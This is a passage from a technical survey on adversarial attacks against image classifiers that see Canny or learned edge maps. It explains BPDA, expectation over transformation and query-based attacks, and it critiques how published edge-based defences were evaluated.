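Except for the simplest pictures, an attacker cannot try every edge map that the allowed pixel changes could produce. PGD avoids this search by following the gradient of the loss, but a Canny detector sets that gradient to zero, so the attacker needs another way to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

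Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three kinds by their cause.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They usually come from an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding or a threshold, so quantisation and the Canny detector both shatter gradients. Gradients can also be shattered when every operation has a derivative but following the gradient does not lead to a high loss.

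A defence produces stochastic gradients when it uses randomness each time it classifies a picture, for example by resizing the picture by a random amount. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defence makes a new draw the next time it classifies the picture.

Gradients vanish or explode when the preprocessor is a long loop, such as one that runs a neural network repeatedly to clean up the image. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. If each round contributes a factor of 0.5, fifty rounds shrink the gradient by a factor of about $10^{15}$, while a factor of 2 per round enlarges it by the same amount.

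Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images of ballots. It attributes them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which often rounded the networks' high-confidence outputs to exactly 0 or 1. A modified loss function overcame the problem.

### Standing in for the missing derivative

Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients is BPDA, which is easiest to derive from the chain rule. For a preprocessor $e$ and a classifier $f$, the gradient that the attacker wants is

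$$\nabla_x L(f(e(x)), y) = J_e(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=e(x)}.$$

The last factor is the classifier's own gradient at the preprocessed picture, which software computes as usual. The problem is $J_e(x)$, the table of derivatives of each preprocessor output value with respect to each input pixel. For rounding, all its entries are zero for almost every input.

Many preprocessors return nearly the picture they receive, so $e(x) \approx x$. The function that returns its input unchanged, called the identity, has a very simple table of derivatives, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Putting that table in place of $J_e(x)$ gives

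$$\nabla_x L(f(e(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=e(x)}.$$

The attacker runs the picture through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result and uses that gradient to change the original picture.

Suppose a preprocessor rounds brightness to eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart, and a pixel has the value 0.340. It rounds to 2/7, or about 0.286, but any value above 0.357 would round to at least 3/7. If the classifier's loss rises with the brightness of this pixel, the attacker adds 2/255 at each step. After two steps the pixel is at 0.356 and its rounded value has not changed. The third step takes it to 0.364, and its rounded value jumps by 0.143, more than four times a budget of 8/255. An attack that used the true derivative of the rounding, which is zero at every step, would never have moved the pixel.

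The approximation makes each step slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues found that enough of these steps still lead to an adversarial example, so BPDA often takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

### Why edge maps need a different stand-in

The general form of BPDA works for any layer without a useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function that behaves like the layer, then runs the real layer in the forward pass and uses the function's derivative in the backward pass.

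Athalye and colleagues needed this form for thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity can't stand in for this encoding because it outputs one number, not ten. Their stand-in replaces each bit with a ramp that is zero up to the brightness at which the bit switches on, then rises steadily.

An edge map has as many pixels as the photograph but does not resemble it. The inside of a black square and the white wall around it both become blank, and only a thin outline remains. The identity is a poor substitute for edge detection when computing gradients, because it assigns all the influence on each edge value to the photograph's pixel at the same position. Both Sobel filters give that pixel a weight of zero, and symmetric smoothing beforehand does not change that. To first order, brightening a pixel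 has no effect on the edge strength there. The edge strength depends on the neighbouring pixels, and the attacker raises it by brightening those on the lighter side and darkening those on the other.

The attacker therefore needs a differentiable version of the detector, such as the one that Sun and colleagues built for Canny. The smoothing and Sobel stages can stay as they are, because they already have derivatives. A smooth step can replace a threshold $t$ on the contrast $c$:

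$$s(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c-t)}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the step is. A steep step closely resembles the real threshold, but it is also almost as flat away from it. With $k = 50$, the slope is 12.5 at the threshold, about 2 at a distance of 0.063 and practically zero at a distance of 0.3. This flatness does little to hinder an attacker with a budget of 8/255, who can only add or remove edges whose contrast is within 0.063 of the threshold.

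An attacker can also train a network to imitate the preprocessor and use that network's derivatives. Räber, Aczel and colleagues did this in *Keep It Real* (2025) for defences that compress and rebuild a photograph before classification. The table gives the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier behind three of these defences, under PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural compression methods, and the CRDR figures are for a setting that fills in realistic texture.

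| Source of the attacker's gradient | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3% | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Classifier alone, preprocessor ignored | 60.8% | 27.2% | 57.4% |
| Preprocessor's own derivative (smoothed for JPEG) | 5.2% | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| Identity stand-in | 10.0% | 3.2% | 50.8% |
| Learned stand-in | 0.2% | 0.02% | 26.6% |

Someone who tested JPEG only by ignoring it would have reported a robust accuracy of about 61% for a system that has almost none. Hyperprior is differentiable from end to end, but its gradient is useless to an attacker. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random noise, the attack did about as badly as before. For CRDR, the real derivative works best. Replacing it with the identity works poorly, probably because CRDR adds texture that was not in the photograph. No single choice gives the strongest attack against all three methods,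 so an evaluator has to try several.

The attacker uses the stand-in only in the backward pass. If it were also used in the forward pass, the classifier would receive pictures that the real system never produces. With the smooth step above, thousands of faint edges might rise from 0.1 to 0.4 and change the classifier's answer, while the real detector would still output zero for all of them. Running the real detector at each step lets the attacker see which edges have actually appeared or vanished and compute the next gradient from that output. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions against two defences, it was completely ineffective against one and many times less effective against the other.

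### Averaging over randomness

Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r$ stands for the defence's random choices, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

The parts of the gradient that depend on one particular draw tend to cancel, leaving a direction that raises the loss on average. If the defence also has a step without a derivative, the attacker uses BPDA within each draw.

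How well averaging works depends on how much the draws have in common. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied defences that add noise to a picture and then remove it with an image generator. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% with averaging. When the attack and the test used the same random choices, accuracy fell to 23.7%. They argue that averaging amounts to a transfer attack, because it optimises against the average of all draws while the test uses a single new one.

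The 23.7% figure is not necessarily the right one for every purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, accepts that a defender may keep fresh randomness secret, provided the attacker knows its distribution. It recommends fixing the randomness to check that the attack works at all. Liu and Wei treat the figure measured with fixed randomness as the genuine robustness and the rest as gradient masking, but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to handle randomness. An ordinary edge detector has no randomness, so the disagreement affects only defences that combine a reduced input with noise.

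### Long loops and estimates from queries

Athalye and colleagues handle vanishing and exploding gradients by searching over different variables. Suppose a preprocessor $e$ moves each picture towards the nearest one that an image generator $h$ can produce. Pictures from the generator should then pass through unchanged, so $e(h(z)) = h(z)$ for any generator input $z$. The attacker can therefore write the picture as $x = h(z)$ and adjust $z$ instead of the pixels, which removes the preprocessor's long loop from the gradient calculation. The attack must still find a generated picture within the allowed distance of the original, which is not always possible.

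An attacker can also do without derivatives and estimate the gradient from the system's answers. One common estimate uses $m$ random directions $u_j$ and a small distance $\sigma$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\, u_j$$

The attack gives a positive weight to directions that raise the loss and a negative weight to those that lower it. Testing every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture separately would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods use random directions and accept a noisier estimate. Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks may well need more than 100,000 queries per picture.

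Edge maps make such estimates harder. If $\sigma$ is so small that no pixel crosses a threshold, both queries return the same loss and the estimate is zero, just like the true gradient. The attacker has to probe with changes large enough to make some edges appear or vanish. Defences that reveal only the final label need a different method, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only moves that leave it misclassified. Carlini and colleagues report that its perturbations are often nearly as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but that it needs many more queries.

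### What makes an adaptive attack strong

These techniques do not guarantee a good test. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had already run adaptive attacks. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole pipeline, especially any preprocessing steps. An attack on the classifier alone is a transfer attack, and its failure is very little evidence that the defence works, as the JPEG figures show. Carlini and colleagues say that withstanding an attacker who does not know about the defence is a bare minimum, and in no way suggests that the defence will withstand other attackers. A transfer attack is still worth running, because a success counts as much as one from any other attack.

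The attacker also needs a loss whose increase means that the attack is getting closer to success. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a network assigns 40% to the correct class and 30% to each of two others. The loss is 0.92, and the answer is right. If it instead assigns 45% to the correct class and 55% to one of the others, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. A safer choice is the margin

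$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. It is positive exactly when the picture is misclassified.

A loss that measures damage to the reduced input, such as the number of edge pixels that change, can produce a weak attack. Räber and colleagues tried something similar by maximising the difference between a photograph and its compressed version. With JPEG at 8/255, this left accuracy at 64.8%, compared with 0.2% for the attack that targeted the classifier's answer through the learned stand-in. A few well-chosen changes can cause a misclassification even when heavier damage does not.

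Next, the attack has to run until it stops improving. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds on more images. For CRDR at 8/255, Räber and colleagues measured accuracies of 24.4% after 10 steps, 10.9% after 50, 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400. Stopping at 10 steps would have overstated the robust accuracy almost fourfold. Making each step slow does not make a defence more robust, since a determined attacker can wait.

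Tramèr and colleagues examined defences combined with adversarial training and found that many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is weak, the network learns to resist only that attack. The same could happen to a network trained on edge maps with an attack poorly adapted to the edge detector.

Attacks still need to be adapted to the defence even when standard software is available. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, left 61.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified at 8/255. PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. The rule for combining predictions masked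 the gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average when computing the perturbations. When they applied these perturbations to the original defence, accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the defence's randomness reduced it to 27.5%, and further tuning reduced it to 11.3%.

### Five warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

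1. One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks. The many-step attack has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker does and more.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the picture with one of another class.
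4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

A naive attack on a Canny pipeline shows both the third and fifth signs, because a zero gradient leaves the picture unchanged whatever the budget. Hyperprior shows the second sign, because the attack that ignored it was far more successful than the one that used its gradient. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any picture plain grey, so accuracy above random guessing at that budget means the attack has failed.

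These signs are good evidence of masking, but their absence is weak evidence against it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, demonstrate this with a defence that adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. They adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255. Under PGD-10, the network without noise scored 50.9%, and a version with noise in its weights scored 60.6%. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 random draws, the noisy version fell to 44.5%, about six points below the network without noise.

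Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist but warn that even this may not catch every case. Athalye and colleagues had already written that the signs might not cover all masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues describe their much longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Researchers still use such lists as proof. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients because it passes three checks, including that white-box attacks do better than black-box ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that many evaluations still lack rigour and that even robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved.

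A more demanding test is to plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this by replacing only the last layer of a network. For each picture, they sample some random perturbations well inside the perturbation budget and others at its limit, then train the new layer to tell the two groups apart. Every perturbation in the outer group then changes the network's answer, so a competent attack should find one. The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the evaluation code for the multi-resolution defence, the pass rate was only 60%.

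The test may be hard to apply to edge maps. If a perturbation from each group leads to the same map, no last layer can separate the two perturbations. Zimmermann and colleagues skip pictures for which the separation is not perfect. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead provides six automatic indicators that detect when a gradient attack is going wrong, and a procedure for fixing each problem.

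Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of its code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One improved version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

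### What a failed attack can establish

Let $c_i(x')$ be 1 if the system classifies $x'$, an altered version of picture $x_i$, correctly and 0 if it does not. For a set $A$ of attacks that stay within the budget,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} c_i(x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a \in A} c_i(a(x_i)) \;\le\; \min_{a \in A}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(a(x_i)).$$

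A system's true robustness is the share of pictures it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is at most the share that survive all the attacks tried, which is at most the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share that survive all the attacks tried. If two attacks each leave 40 of 100 pictures correctly classified, but only 15 pictures survive both, the robust accuracy is at most 15%, not 40%.

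High measured accuracy under attack can mean either that the system is robust or that the attacks were weak, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone. A successful attack, however, is conclusive evidence against a robustness claim. If a designer claims 60% accuracy at 8/255 and someone finds perturbations within that budget that reduce accuracy to 30%, the claim is false.

The perturbations must stay within the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected the first version of their report because a bug had allowed changes ten times too large, and they now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program. An attack that reduces a claimed accuracy of 60% to 30% refutes the claim but does not show that the defence is worthless, since 30% may still be well above what an undefended network achieves. To show that the true accuracy is at least 30%, the designer would need a certificate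 like the one Chen and colleagues computed for two-level digits.

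## Tests in which the attack ignores the edge detector

The results most favourable to edges come from attacks that treat the edge map as ordinary input or leave it out. Borji's study, the largest example, proposes two defences and covers ten datasets, from handwritten digits and traffic signs to dog breeds and sketches.

### An edge map as a fourth channel

Edge-guided adversarial training, the first of Borji's defences, adds the Canny edge map to a picture's three colour channels as a fourth. Each round of training has three steps:

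1. FGSM or PGD perturbs all four channels, as if the edge map were one more colour.
2. The edge detector runs on the perturbed picture, and the new edge map replaces the perturbed one.
3. The network's parameters change so as to lower the average of the losses on the clean and the attacked picture.

At test time, the system again replaces the edge channel with a newly computed map. Borji also trained networks without the second step. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD-40 at 8/255.

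| Input and training | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then edges recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, ordinary training | 88.7% | 1.8% | – |
| Image only, adversarial training | 80.7% | 45.0% | – |
| Image and edges, ordinary training | 86.0% | 1.9% | 30.6% |
| Image and edges, adversarial training | 78.8% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Image and edges, adversarial training with recomputed edges | 83.4% | 15.5% | 66.1% |

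The full method raises accuracy under attack from 45.0% to 66.1% and slightly improves clean accuracy. Borji puts the best published result of the time at about 67%. At 32/255 the gain under attack is larger, from 5.6% to 39.2%, but the image-only network had largely failed to train at that budget and classified only 31.6% of clean pictures correctly. In the PGD-40 experiments, average accuracy over all ten datasets, with clean and attacked pictures combined, rises from about 52% to about 67%.

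### What the attacker was allowed to change

The last row of the table gives two accuracies for the same attack. The network classifies 15.5% of the pictures correctly if the perturbed edge map is left in place, and 66.1% if it is replaced with a new one. The difference of about fifty points therefore comes from a perturbation that the system discards before classifying.

During training, this network received only freshly extracted edge maps, so it never learned to resist small changes to the edge channel. PGD exploits this weakness by altering the edge channel directly, and it selects colour changes that raise the loss when combined with those altered edges. The system then replaces the altered edges with recomputed ones, so the network receives a different input from the one the colour changes were optimised for.

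Unlike the attacker in these tests, a real attacker cannot change the edge channel directly but knows that the system will compute it from the submitted picture. A fairer test would perturb only the colours and recompute the edges after every step. This would not require approximating the Canny detector, because the attacker could treat the edge map as fixed when computing each gradient. Borji's attacks recompute the edges only once, after the last step.

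When Borji combined edges with two forms of adversarial training that need less computation, the results fitted this reading. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, recomputing the edges raised the full method's accuracy under PGD-50 from 0% to 98.6%, the same as its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a method called free adversarial training, the attack did not go through the edge channel, and recomputing the edges only changed accuracy from 45.1% to 45.2%. The image-only network scored 44.9%, so adding edges raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

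Some of the tests also gave the defence information it could not have in real use. For several datasets, Borji computed the new edge map from the average of all four channels, including the old edge map. That map came from the clean picture, and a perturbation of 8/255 barely alters a map of zeros and ones. On traffic signs, under FGSM at 8/255, the full method scored 84.4% with edges computed from all four channels and 61.0% with edges computed from the colours alone. The adversarially trained image-only network scored 60.7%. On other datasets the choice made much less difference, and on CIFAR-10 including the old edge map slightly lowered the score.

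In the test on telling dogs from cats, the full method at 32/255 classified 81.7% of clean pictures correctly and 97.2% of those attacked with PGD-40. A competent attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the picture unchanged. A likely cause is that the attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation. With only two classes, a network trained on such perturbations can learn to infer the label from their pattern. The image-only network's accuracy also rose under FGSM, from 81.9% to 98.5%, so edges are not the cause. These figures are still included in the ten-dataset averages.

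### Classifying from the edges alone

Borji's simplest system extracts the edges of an attacked picture and passes only those to a network trained on clean edge maps. This is the only test so far that discards the rest of the image. On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy is 49.0% on clean pictures, 25.9% under PGD-40 at 8/255 and 25.3% at 32/255. Under FGSM it is 25.8% at both budgets.

An attack with four times the perturbation budget should do far more damage. By the earlier calculation, an attacker can add or remove edges whose contrast is within $2\epsilon$ of the threshold, and that margin grows from 0.06 to 0.25 of the brightness range. If the larger budget barely helps an attack, that is one of the warning signs of masked gradients.

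The initial drop is just as odd. Accuracy falls by 23 points at the smaller budget and stays there at the larger one, whichever attack Borji uses. Some of that loss may come from a difference in how the software drew edges for clean and for attacked pictures. Running the attack code with a budget of zero would reveal such a difference, but Borji reports no such run. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy falls more as one would expect, from 77.5% on clean pictures to 75.7%, 68.3% and 38.0% under PGD-40 at budgets of 8/255, 32/255 and 64/255. The edge maps there clearly change once the budget is large, even though the attack does not target them.

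### Is the edge map a checksum?

Borji compares the edge map in the first defence to a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. When the colours mislead, the network can fall back on the edges. To test this, Borji blanked out one channel at a time on Fashion MNIST. An ordinarily trained network that took both inputs had 76.8% accuracy without the edges and 16.1% without the image. PGD training with recomputed edges at 64/255 shifted the network's reliance towards edges, giving 44.7% accuracy without the edges and 76.0% without the image.

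A checksum works because someone computed it from the original file, but this system computes the edges from the attacked picture, so it has nothing trustworthy to compare them with.

Borji also argues that any adaptive attack must alter the edges and that people would probably notice the damage, but both claims are doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained on edges alone reaches about 54% accuracy on clean images, while the full method reaches 83.4%. Many of the full method's correct answers must therefore depend on colour, and an attacker can target those without changing any edges. Changes to the edges need not be visible either, because faint edges lie close to the detector's threshold, where a small change to the image can add or remove them.

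### Attacks meant to get around the detector

Borji also tried attacks that don't need a gradient through the Canny step. One was a transfer attack, which computes perturbations on a substitute network trained to imitate the defended one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack was weaker than the direct one, leaving the full method at 76.7% accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the substitute classified only 0.8% of clean pictures correctly, hardly better than guessing, so perturbations computed on it don't meaningfully test the method.

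The Boundary Attack was more promising, since it needs only the system's outputs. On 500 MNIST digits, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with both inputs to 0%, but recomputing the edges brought accuracy back to 94.5%, which shows that the attack had queried the network without the edge step. An attack on the complete system would have kept only images that the system misclassified, so the result would have been the size of the perturbation needed, not a high accuracy. The Boundary Attack's perturbations are also barely large enough to change the classification, so almost any later processing can undo them.

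Two further experiments came closer to an adaptive attack. In one, Borji replaced the Canny detector with HED, a learned edge detector that outputs continuous values, and trained a classifier on its edge maps. On 500 photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, five-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the HED system's accuracy from 79.3% to 0.3%. The same attacked photographs reduced the accuracy of a separate classifier that took Canny edge maps as input from 76.7% to 54.8%.

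In the other experiment, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then builds an image from the result) learned to imitate Canny maps of MNIST digits. Attacks on the autoencoder and its classifier succeeded, but the resulting images mostly failed to fool the classifier trained on real Canny maps. Borji attributes this to the detector's binary output, which removes the small changes that a continuous map passes on.

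That explanation is plausible, but it is about these two attacks, not the defence. Both attacks took their gradient from a different classifier and used the stand-in for the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so they were transfer attacks rather than BPDA. When Sun and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on classifiers behind a plain Canny detector, the classifiers remained vulnerable.

### Redrawing the picture from its edges

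Borji's second defence classifies a new image generated from the edges of the original. It uses a conditional GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image from an edge map, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A classifier is trained on the generated images. At test time, the system extracts the input's edges, generates an image from them and classifies that image.

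On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, this method was as accurate as an ordinary classifier on clean pictures and much more accurate under FGSM and PGD-40. Training the generator on edges from attacked pictures helped further. On CIFAR-10 and a set of icons, the drawings were poor, and the method was less accurate than the ordinary classifier on clean pictures but still more accurate under attack.

If $h$ is the generator, the system computes $f(h(e(x)))$. The drawing depends on the photograph only through its edge map, so the generator can add plausible colour but cannot recover anything the edge detector discarded. If an attacker can change the edge map, the generator will draw from the changed map. Borji suggests that an attack on the generator would be noticeable because the drawings would look wrong, but in an automatic system nobody looks at them. The generator is also differentiable, so the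 Canny step is the only obstacle to an adaptive attack.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) later applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The method adds noise to an encoded version of the attacked picture and uses the picture's Canny edges to guide the removal. Unlike Borji's generator, the model receives the encoded picture as well as the edges, so a perturbation can reach it through either.

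### Edge maps of medical scans

Kansana and colleagues compared classifiers trained on medical images with classifiers trained on Canny edge maps of the same images. One dataset has brain scans with and without tumours, and the other has 1,823 chest X-rays of healthy people, people with viral pneumonia and people with COVID-19. The attack was FGSM, which could change each pixel of the brain scans by up to 0.015, or about four brightness levels. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

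| Network | Brain scans | Brain edges | X-rays | X-ray edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 97% → 56% | 95% → 86% | 92% → 68% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet50 | 79% → 67% | 82% → 66% | 75% → 30% | 87% → 82% |
| VGG16 | 85% → 22% | 77% → 73% | 89% → 12% | 86% → 72% |
| VGG19 | 85% → 20% | 77% → 68% | 87% → 13% | 87% → 72% |
| InceptionV3 | 94% → 11% | 89% → 29% | 95% → 7% | 90% → 55% |
| DenseNet121 | 93% → 8% | 84% → 40% | 93% → 8% | 86% → 52% |

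The edge-based networks did better under attack in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. Kansana and colleagues computed the adversarial noise separately for each network, so these are not transfer attacks on the classifiers. For the edge-based networks, however, they added the noise to the edge map after the edge detector had run, not to the original scan.

Because the edge map is binary, rounding each pixel would remove noise of 0.015 and restore every network to its clean accuracy. The low entries are therefore the surprising ones. InceptionV3 lost 60 points on brain edges to noise that rounding would remove. The perturbed maps still contain every edge of the originals, so the weakness is in the network.

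Kansana and colleagues also attacked a scan with a budget of 0.04 and then extracted its edges. The noise was barely perceptible in the scan but plainly visible in the edge map, which is evidence against their own hypothesis. They did not report how the edge-based classifier performs on such maps.

Relying on FGSM weakens the comparison further, because FGSM takes only one step and an attack with more steps might have succeeded. At 8/255, Borji's ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 35.9% under FGSM but only 1.8% under PGD-40, which takes 40 steps.

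Kansana and colleagues then retrained every network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and attacked the networks again with fresh noise. The small CNN's accuracy rose from 56% to 74% on attacked scans and from 86% to 91% on attacked edges. InceptionV3 reached 38% on attacked brain edges, but its accuracy on clean ones fell from 89% to 77%.

### Smoothing everything except the edges

An edge map can also guide how strongly to blur each part of a photograph. In *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Jalalpour and Feng (2021) blurred regions with few edges more strongly than regions with many, then reduced the picture to 128 colours. They set the Canny detector's thresholds automatically for each picture.

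They tested it on 2,000 ImageNet pictures against an iterated form of FGSM and against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest decision boundary. They computed the perturbations on the undefended classifiers and cleaned the pictures afterwards. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Cleaning step | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.15% |
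| Four bits per colour | 77.85% | 5.4% |
| JPEG | 91.35% | 38% |
| Uniform Gaussian blur | 88.7% | 77.15% |
| Uniform blur and 128 colours | 85.2% | 80.65% |
| Edge-guided blur and 128 colours | 90.25% | 81.9% |

Edge guidance improves little on a uniform blur with the same number of colours, gaining about five points against DeepFool and one against iterated FGSM. JPEG scores highest against DeepFool, but in the later tests by Räber and colleagues, an attack adapted to JPEG left another ImageNet classifier with almost no accuracy. DeepFool's perturbations are so small that nearly any processing disturbs them, and Wang and colleagues themselves call them easy to remove. The study is an early test of a preprocessing defence, and its attacker never sees the preprocessing.

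### Sharpening a picture before anyone attacks it

Recent work turns the order around. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, consider someone who controls a picture before an attacker can get hold of it, for example before sending it over a network. They sharpen it:

$$x^r = x + \alpha\,(K * x)$$

The filter $K$ measures how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a pixel is 0.50 and all its neighbours are 0.45, then $K * x$ is 0.4, and with $\alpha = 0.15$ the pixel rises to 0.56.

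This method is the opposite of input abstraction, because it strengthens texture and does not deliberately discard anything. Liang and Pun's reasoning is also the opposite of Borji's. They accept that networks rely on texture, and argue that strengthening it moves an image away from the decision boundary, so an attacker has to change the image more.

In Liang and Pun's main example, the attacker computes perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tries them on 17 other networks. At a budget of 10/255, sharpening with $\alpha = 0.15$ raised average accuracy under attack from 41.3% to 56.0%. Average clean accuracy over 18 networks fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, and to 93.4% with $\alpha = 0.25$. Liang and Pun also tested attacks with full access to the network, and found that sharpening helped most at small budgets.

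No processing step follows the attack here, so the result does not depend on a masked gradient. It does depend on the transfer setting and on how the perturbation budget is counted. The 10/255 budget is measured from the sharpened picture, but sharpening can itself change a pixel by more than that, about 15/255 in the example above. Sharpening also does not help when the attacker alters the picture before it is sharpened.

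The same formula, adding the output of an edge-like filter to the picture, can also be used as an attack. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained the nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter to make classifiers err. Adding the filtered picture to the original changed ImageNet networks' answers on 30% to 80% of pictures, depending on the network.

Their filter resembles a standard edge filter, with about −1 in the centre, 0.8 at the sides and −0.5 in the corners. Its effect on a straight vertical edge depends on its column sums, which are roughly −0.25, 0.61 and −0.26, the same pattern of signs as a sharpening filter. On a fine checkerboard it does the opposite, darkening light pixels and lightening dark ones. A filter can therefore strengthen edges and still scramble the finest texture, so strengthening edges does not by itself protect a classifier.

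### What counts as knowing the system

An attack that ignores preprocessing represents one kind of real attacker, who prepares pictures for an ordinary classifier without knowing how the target preprocesses them. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning attacked pictures, tests this attacker separately from one who uses BPDA to attack through the cleaning step. Users can compare the two results to see how much of the protection depends on keeping the cleaning step secret.

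*ShapePuri* (Li and Kainz, 2026) uses shape only during training, brightening or darkening attacked pictures according to each pixel's distance from the object's outline. At test time the classifier is an ordinary network, with no preprocessing for an attack to ignore. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it scored 81.64% under AutoAttack, and 79.39% when Canny edges replaced the distances in training. The best adversarially trained network in the paper's comparison scored 59.64%.

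The same classifier scored 83.55% on perturbations computed on a much smaller network, a ResNet-50, which is less than two points above 81.64%. Direct access to a network's gradient usually gives an attacker a far larger advantage. Li and Kainz say in one place that the attacked and trained models are the same, but in another they say only that the architectures are identical. If the attack ran on a copy without the defended parameters, 81.64% is also a transfer result.

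Any transfer test needs a control that measures how well an ordinary network, with no edge detector, classifies the same attacked pictures. Kansana and colleagues provide one. FGSM noise computed on their small CNN cut that network's accuracy on brain scans from 97% to 50%, but left ResNet50's unchanged at 78% and lowered VGG16's by one point. None of these networks used edges, so an edge-based classifier that kept its accuracy under the same noise might have done so only because it was a different network from the one attacked.

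## Adaptive attacks on classifiers that see only edges

An attacker who knows that a classifier sees only edges will try to make the edge detector produce the wrong edges. Learned detectors, which are themselves neural networks, provide almost no protection. The Canny detector is harder to attack, but how much harder depends largely on the images.

### Fooling a learned edge detector

In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2020) attacked HED, the learned detector that Borji also used. HED gives every pixel a probability of being an edge, and its training loss compares those probabilities with a correct edge map. The attack uses a version of this loss and takes ten gradient-sign steps with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones.

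The attacker can pursue different goals by changing the target map in the loss. Cosgrove and Yuille tried moving the output away from the correct map, erasing all edges, marking edges everywhere, and swapping edges with blanks. They first had to change HED's loss, which weights edge pixels by the number of blank pixels in the map and vice versa. With that weighting, if the target map is all edges, the loss is zero and has no gradient, so they gave both kinds of pixel equal weight.

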